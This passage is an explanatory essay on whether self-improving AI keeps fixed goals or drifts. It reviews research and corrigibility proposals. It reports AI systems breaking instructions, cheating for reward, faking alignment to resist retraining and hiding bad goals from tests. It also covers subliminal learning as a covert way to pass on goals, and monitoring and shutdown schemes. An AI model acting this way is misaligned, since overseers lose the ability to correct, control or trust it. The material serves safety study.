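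GPT-5 mini never broke the rule requiring it to pass on full records when nobody argued against it, but it broke the rule almost every time when comments urged privacy. When the rule required privacy and the comments argued for fuller data, it almost never broke the rule. In a similar test on a payment system, the agent was instructed to favour speed over an extra security check. Under pressure to add the check, GPT-5 mini was breaking this rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy, and on another pair of rules it drifted towards security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, exporting full user records against its instructions and telling the user so.

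Most of this drift was towards aims that developers commonly train models to respect. GPT-5 mini drifted from the goal in its system prompt, but it could also be described as keeping a preference for privacy from its training, which eventually overrode the instruction. This second description is closer to the fixed-goal picture, since the agent already had the preference and needed only a reason to act on it. Arike and colleagues had noticed something similar when they wrote their pressure messages, which worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty.

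Someone who knew a model's training could therefore partly predict where it would drift. An attacker could use the same knowledge, for example by inventing a security warning to make an agent ignore legitimate orders. But Saebo and colleagues did little to isolate the causes, and all their rules concerned privacy or security, so nobody knows whether the same pattern would appear if the choice were between, say, readable code and fast code. Some rule-breaking without pressure also seems to have been incompetence, since a second AI model that looked only for deliberate violations found none in several of those runs.

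### Changes passed on through training

In the trading and coding tests, the network stayed the same throughout. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) is closer to the drift account because it studies agents that change as they work, by retraining their model, adding to their memory, making new tools or revising the sequence of steps they follow. The study calls harmful results of these changes "misevolution" and found them even in agents built on the best models available. Instructions warning the agents about the problem helped but didn't solve it.

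The harms included weaker safety behaviour, cheating to obtain a reward, and making and reusing insecure tools. Not all of these involve a change of goal. An agent that writes a tool with a security hole and uses it for months may still be pursuing the goal its owners gave it, but doing so badly. An agent that learns to cheat for its reward resembles the factory AI that always maximised the number on its counter. Weaker safety behaviour is the best candidate for real drift, because the agent stops respecting limits its makers trained into it, though this doesn't by itself mean it has a new goal.

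A model's preferences might also reach its successor through training data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
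2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train another model, the student, on the remaining lists, without ever showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. Sometimes it now says cats far more often than before.

If a self-improving AI trained its successors on its own output, subliminal learning could pass on traits without anyone noticing, because the data would look harmless. This could cause drift if a successor acquired an accidental quirk of its predecessor. But an AI trying to preserve its goals could also use subliminal learning to pass them on, even if its developers inspected all the training data.

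Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. The original experiments on openly available models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves computation by leaving a network's existing numerical weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank determines how many numbers are trained. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries, but an addition of rank 8 needs only 64,000 trainable numbers. This restriction forces the student to match the teacher's number sequences with a few simple changes, one of which may also affect its preference for certain animals.

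The table shows how often a Qwen student model mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the student mentioned them in 8.9 per cent of its answers. The training included the model's usual system prompt, which begins by identifying it as Qwen.

| Rank of the addition | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested with an empty system prompt |
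|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect rises with the rank and then falls. Across the animals that Nief and colleagues tested, it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also nearly disappeared when the system prompt was empty. Switching off the trained addition only while the model was processing the word "Qwen" removed most of the preference. The student seemed to have learned to favour an animal when a particular name was present, which is much less than acquiring a new goal.

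Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. That conclusion is strongest for the small open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI hasn't said how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there. Both groups studied a single step from teacher to student, so their results don't show whether such changes would accumulate, cancel out or fade over many generations.

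### Whether the preferences form one ranking

The fixed-goal picture applies only to a system whose choices serve some settled goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are like this by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each option.

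They then tried to explain the choices with a utility function. Because the models sometimes changed their answers, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ² that measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x is 1 point better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no assignment of numbers fits the recorded choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

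The fit improved as models became larger. One simple check was for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, as the factory AI did with bolts, screws and nails. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to the gambles' expected utility. When answering freely instead of choosing between two options, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

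Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. These findings support one part of the fixed-goal picture, that training produces unintended goals which ordinary testing misses.

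Different large models also produced similar rankings, which the researchers thought was probably because the models had learned from much the same text. Goals chosen at random from a space with many dimensions would have almost nothing in common, so ordinary training seems to move models towards similar goals. This is only weak evidence about how a model's goals would change if it redesigned itself.

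Later work supports the finding about consistency but raises doubts about what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven newer models on choices about religion, animals, countries and policy. A single ranking predicted, on average, 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for checking, but the study's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its actions. Preferences inferred from its decisions under uncertainty described its later actions much better. A model may have consistent preferences about world events without trying to bring about the events it prefers.

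### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. They asked whether models fail in the same way every time, as a system with the wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. Their method splits the average error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

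Suppose the bolt factory needs 100 tonnes of steel, and three AI systems each place two orders. A system's error is the average squared distance of its orders from 100. Its bias is the distance between its average order and 100, and its variance measures how far its orders lie from that average.

| Orders, in tonnes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
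| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If the correct order is 100 tonnes, a system that always orders 110 acts as if it had a slightly different goal. A system that orders 90 and then 110 has the right goal on average but doesn't pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

The researchers measured what share of the error was random in models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually by running each question or task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The random share was still larger in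 the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

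Hägele and colleagues predicted that advanced AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They reasoned partly that very few possible systems steadily optimise any one thing. But developers train systems to complete tasks and keep the ones that do, rather than choosing systems at random, which weakens this argument.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* also objects that the share of error that is random does not show how much error of either kind there is. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, nearly all its error would be random, but it would have very little error. A rock would be perfectly coherent by this measure, because it always does the same thing. In reply, Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, agreed that such numbers were possible but thought they would describe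 a much better situation. He also expected measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments would.

The objection is right about the measure. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 10, while a larger one has 4 and 6. Variance has risen from 20 to 60 per cent of the total error, yet the larger model has less error of both kinds. The reply is reasonable for errors like these, since a bias that shrinks towards zero is good news. The reply is less reassuring about a system that hides its goal, because a model that answers correctly whenever people test it shows no bias in the tests. The critic complained that Hägele and colleagues had largely assumed this would not happen.

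### Whether the two results conflict

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, found that larger models become more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, found that they sometimes become less coherent. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the papers measured different things. The first averages many answers to short questions, which removes most of the random variation before the ranking is fitted. The second measures that variation and finds most of it in long tasks.

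A single system could produce both results. Suppose a model picks the option it ranks higher 80 per cent of the time. Its majority choices over many repetitions could form a perfectly consistent ranking. But if a task requires ten such choices in a row, the model will follow that ranking throughout in only about 11 per cent of attempts. Its preferences would therefore look clear in short answers but incoherent in long projects. The results also agree where the tasks are most alike, since larger models became more consistent on easy questions too.

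The disagreement about future systems depends largely on whether models learn to correct themselves during long tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduces the variance in proportion to their number but doesn't affect the bias. An AI can't average actions that it can take only once, but it could compare several plans before acting or have copies of itself check its work. A self-improving AI would have good reason to develop such methods, because random errors get in the way of almost any goal. The errors that remained would be consistent ones, so the system would look more like the fixed-goal picture.

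Bias, or consistent error, can arise because a model fails to learn its training objective or because that objective differs from what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues saw little of the second kind because their tasks had correct answers, but they worried that it would dominate when models were capable and the objective was badly specified. The Hugging Face attack may be an example. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. That looks more like pursuit of a misspecified goal than drift or random error.

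### Whether models protect their goals

A system with settled preferences would have a reason to protect them. In December 2024, researchers reported that Claude 3 Opus sometimes acted to keep training from changing its values, although nobody had instructed it to. Follow-up work in 2025 found such behaviour in only a few of the models it examined.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether AI models oppose changes to their own preferences. They described futures in which a model had come to prefer an outcome it currently ranked lower, and asked the model to rank those futures against other outcomes. They then checked whether it rated a future lower when the preference being reversed was stronger. This pattern was more pronounced in larger models. An agent that judges a new goal by its present one would be expected to answer this way. But the models may also have learned the pattern from human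 writing, since people often dislike the thought of losing their deepest convictions. Mazeika and colleagues noted that their results don't show today's models actively resisting changes.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models adopt a new goal when their instructions change. Each model ran a trading fund for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal, but left the record of its earlier decisions in place. The GPT and Gemini models immediately switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length usually adopted the new goal.

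Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that carried on had missed the new instruction or chosen to put their earlier behaviour first. The models' habit of copying their own record could explain the result even if they had no wish to keep the old goal. Either way, the fund was still buying high-emission stocks after the order to stop. An AI can resist correction through habit alone, well before it can understand why it might want to resist.

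## What each picture asks of those who want to keep control

A precaution against drift can be useless against a bad goal that never changes, so people who want to keep control of a self-improving AI need to know which failure they are guarding against. The failure depends on whether the AI's initial goals were good and whether later versions keep them. Initial goals are good here if people would be content with the result if a very powerful AI pursued them.

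### Good or bad goals, kept or drifting

| Initial goals | Later versions | What goes wrong | When people could see it | Whether they could still correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | keep them | Nothing, if people judged the goals correctly | – | Perhaps not, because the AI protects its goals |
| Good | drift | A later version aims at something else | When a version can act on the difference, or earlier if someone compares versions | Yes, by restoring an earlier version, until a changed one is too powerful to stop |
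| Bad | keep them | The results get worse as the AI gains power | When the AI has options its makers never considered | Only by changing the goal before the AI can resist |
| Bad | drift | The AI moves from one bad goal to another | At any stage, in a different form each time | Earlier versions won't help, but an AI that doesn't protect its goals may accept new ones |

Good goals that drift and bad goals that persist can look the same from outside, since in both cases the AI behaves well for a while and then does harm. In the bolt factory, a saved copy from before the change of goal would go back to making bolts. A saved copy of the AI that maximised the counter would sooner or later repeat the disaster. The engineers might tell the two apart by giving the saved copy the new version's powers in a simulation. If it also tried to corner the region's steel, its goal was wrong from the start.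 (If it didn't, it might only have lacked the ability to think of the plan.)

Drift is unlikely to repair a bad goal by accident, since hardly any random change leads towards what people want.

A formula can compare the two dangers. Let p be the chance that the initial goals are good, d the chance that any one upgrade spoils them, and n the number of upgrades that nobody checks. The chance that the AI still has good goals at the end is

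p(1 − d)^n.

Suppose a careful team has a 90 per cent chance of getting the goals right, but each of 50 upgrades has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling them. The chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.99^50, or about 0.54. A second team's AI never drifts, but the team has only a 50 per cent chance of getting the goals right, so its chance of a good outcome is 0.5. The teams face nearly the same risk, but the first mainly needs help preventing drift, while the second needs help getting the goals right at the start.

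| Improvement | p = 0.9, d = 0.01, n = 50 | p = 0.5, d = 0, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Raise p by 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Halve d | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Halve n | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The formula assumes that goals are either wholly good or wholly spoiled, that spoiled goals never recover, that nobody intervenes, and that every upgrade carries the same risk, independently of the others. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Suppose instead that the upgrade procedure has a 40 per cent chance of containing a fault that spoils the goals on first use. The careful team's chance would still be 0.54, but halving the number of upgrades would no longer improve it.

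### Checking each successor

If the danger is drift, engineers should check each successor before it designs the next one. Suppose their check catches 80 per cent of harmful changes, and each time it catches one, they return to the previous version and try again. The risk per upgrade falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the careful team's chance of a good outcome rises to about 0.81. The engineers also need to keep the original version and compare each successor with it, because changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in goals.

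OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes close to this. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, which amounts to going back a step and trying a different upgrade.

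A check can catch only the failures it tests for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It could do this only because people could still withdraw the model.

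The risk of spoiling an AI's goals grows with each unchecked upgrade, so there is reason to limit how many happen between thorough checks. If each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the goals, the risk is about 10 per cent after ten unchecked upgrades and about 40 per cent after 50. More importantly, after 50 upgrades the AI may be too powerful for anyone to restore the old version. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

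### Better goals or weaker pursuit

Checking for changes does nothing about a goal that was wrong from the start. People would then need to get the initial goals right, limit how hard the AI pursues them, or make sure the AI accepts correction.

In a later essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, argued against relying on perfect goals. He accepted that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost no value, so he didn't want developers to attempt what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with goals so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. He pointed out that such an AI would also take over the world, and would differ only in what it did afterwards. He preferred AIs that follow instructions safely.

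Carlsmith thought this goal allows more room for error. An AI with strange goals can still be safe if it reliably refuses to deceive people, escape from its developers or resist shutdown. He compared this to image classifiers, which label pictures somewhat differently from people and make odd mistakes, yet can be reliable enough for practical use. He admitted that an AI with long-term ambitions might look for the nearest plan that its refusals didn't cover. He also thought it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power.

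Limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal can reduce the damage if the goal is wrong. In the model with manufactured goods and clean air, most of the loss came from converting the last of the air, so an AI that stopped early would have done little harm.

A modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, doesn't limit what an AI might do to achieve it. The limit has to apply to the resources and time the AI can use or the actions it can take. This also restricts the useful work it can do, so a developer who doesn't impose such limits may get ahead. A limited AI would also need a reason to limit its successor, since an unlimited successor might achieve the same goal more reliably.

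### Locking goals or keeping them open

Making the goals unchangeable would prevent drift, but it would also make any mistake in them permanent. If nobody can change the goals, the chance of a good outcome is simply p. If overseers can change them, let r be the chance that they find and repair bad initial goals, and e the chance that somebody uses the same access to spoil good ones. The chance of a good outcome is then

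p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r.

Suppose r is 0.6 and e is 0.1. If p is 0.5, keeping the goals open gives a chance of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for locking them. If p is 0.9, locking them is slightly better, at 0.9 compared with 0.87. Locking is better only when p exceeds about 0.86, and the developers can't measure p directly. They might be very confident in an AI because it had learned to pass their tests.

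Ideally, e is low and r is high, so the AI accepts changes from its overseers and resists all others, including changes it accidentally makes to itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone, including criminals. It treats designing an agent that defers to legitimate authority and still refuses misuse as an unsolved problem. A developer, an operator and a user may also give conflicting orders, and engineering alone can't settle whose should come first.

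### An attempt to specify corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to work out what goals such an AI would need. They define a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or switch it off. It also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds only successors that are also corrigible.

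They thought penalties for deception would not be enough, because an AI that gained from misleading people would look for a method that the definition of deception didn't cover. Making the AI uncertain about its goal would not be enough either. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

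Soares and colleagues then studied a simpler problem, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its ordinary work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down after a press. The reward for shutdown is difficult to set. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 points and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. By giving up 1 point, the AI can make sure either that they press it or that they don't.

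| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | prevents it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | causes it |

The AI leaves the button alone if shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. But the value of carrying on changes over time. If the AI came to expect 1,000 points from its ordinary work, it would have a strong reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues therefore used a version of Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, which adds a correction to U_S. If the AI's first action is a, the correction is

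f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. After a press, the AI gets the points that it would have expected from carrying on, minus those that it expects from shutting down. Both outcomes therefore have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues proved that this AI shuts down after a press and won't give up any of its ordinary work, however little, to change the chance of one.

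The same proof revealed a flaw. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery, and it would take slightly more work to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. The AI won't do that work, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses if the machines keep running after a press. This flaw is particularly serious in a self-improving AI because every upgrade creates a successor, so the AI's corrigibility might disappear at the first upgrade even if its ordinary goal survived.

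The AI also acts as though nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to get the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, and because the AI assumes the button stays unpressed, it values this plan at 10 points. An AI that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after bad news, so that people would press it.

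Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an AI that is active in the world. If it stopped halfway through constructing a building, it could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely might require it to keep working for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

### Newer proposals

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but may be an advantage if the agent doesn't regard its goal as settled. The paper also reviews a result by Orseau and Armstrong, who showed that interruptions need not distort what certain learning algorithms learn. Their guarantee holds only for those algorithms and only in the long run.

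It also describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. In the bolt factory, such an agent would prefer more bolts to fewer whether it was going to stop at noon or at six. But it would have no preference between the two stopping times, so it would have no reason to give up bolts to change when people shut it down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* relaxes the requirements by limiting them to specified circumstances. In those circumstances, the agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent requests. The agent may also encourage people to shut it down, which could be useful if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

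*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) goes further and proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues raised the worry that an AI unable to reach the switch would manipulate people into using it, perhaps by doing harm. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) offers a way to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The AI scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward. Suppose a job earns 10 points under the present goal but only 4 if the overseers change the goal, and preventing the change loses the AI 1 point. An ordinary agent expects 4 points if it allows the change and 9 if it prevents it, so it prevents it. Hudson's agent scores doing the job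 without preventing the change at 10 and preventing the change at 9, so it accepts the change.

The coin-toss trick should also fail against this scoring, because preventing a press without giving anything up wouldn't make heads any more likely. Hudson's agent tries to raise only its immediate score, which itself limits how hard it pursues its goal. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and, through written instructions, in language models. These tests don't show whether a system would keep such a goal while redesigning itself.

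*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. Such an AI would try to help the person in charge correct its flaws. In one example, it notices that it is using more resources every day than it needs, and checks with that person. An AI like this might help reverse its own drift.

*The Veto Variable* attributes to Christiano the related idea that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility a stable attractor, a state the system returns to after a small disturbance. The earlier model of accumulating drift assumed that nothing would pull the goals back. An attractor would pull them back, as long as the AI still wanted correction after each disturbance.

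*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that an AI can be corrigible without being beneficial, and the reverse. An AI can remain fully under its overseers' control and carry out a terrible order, while one that ignores everybody may happen to do good.

### Whether good goals should be permanent

Even if designers found good goals and could safely lock them in, doing so might be a mistake. Hanson has observed that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. In 2017 he said that keeping all future generations under the present one's control would be very hard and not obviously worth attempting. He thinks human values have changed mostly through competition, chance and economic growth, with reflection playing little part, and that they would keep changing even without AI.

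Carlsmith replied, in an essay on Hanson's criticisms, that such drift would be a reason for more control. If our descendants' values were going to drift until their world seemed worthless to us, anyone who cared about the future should want to influence those values. He thought people should still leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection, so he wasn't arguing for fixing today's opinions forever.

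Hanson had asked whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thought this a poor test, since almost anyone is glad to have their own values, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He proposed asking whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this doesn't help Hanson, who denies that reason had much to do with such changes in values. Carlsmith remained uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thought that writers on AI risk should take that unease seriously.

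If Aristotle had built an AI and locked in his own goals, including the defence of slavery, he would have believed that it kept good goals when, by our standards, it kept bad ones. So even designers who trust their engineering completely have a reason to leave an AI's goals open to correction, if they expect people to keep learning about what is good.

Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He writes that no generation really chooses what comes next as long as competition or random drift is strong. He suggests three clearer versions of the fear of "losing control of our future": that even the most powerful people might have little influence over their own lives, that people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world,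 or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future for the first time.

Any of these could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compared the missed chance to the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which had more to do with politics than with engineering. One reader replied that a misaligned AI could still destroy humanity's potential to take control. Losing control of a particular AI is a narrower danger, because people can lose the power to switch off a machine whether or not they ever had power over the course of history.

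### Checks during training

In 2026 developers began to require more checks while models were still in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it looked for problems in smaller runs. The company also expanded its monitoring, using classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and send anything concerning to automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious violation, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

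OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The model for this is the safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies earlier, during training, which is important for self-improvement because a model can help to build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since new and complex behaviour emerges at each level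 of ability.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report on the guidelines, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's alignment training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its actions.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
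4. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company begins a plan to pause all the affected runs.
5. After investigating a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when people are testing them. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Both measures would help against a model that hides a bad goal, but the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use.

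Several vetoes may give less protection than they seem to. If three reviewers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But they read the same safety case and may all miss a flaw it leaves out. They also work for the company that wants to train the model. According to 卜's report, auditors would have enough access to verify the case, which would reduce this risk.

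By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and favours training without live internet access. Alignment becomes more important once a model has broader access, so the company must judge how the model will behave with that access partly from how it behaved in isolation. A model with a fixed but wrong goal could pass such a review.

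InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports another proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. They want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each threshold. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, giving an AI good goals and preventing them from drifting would not be enough to keep people in control.

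OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
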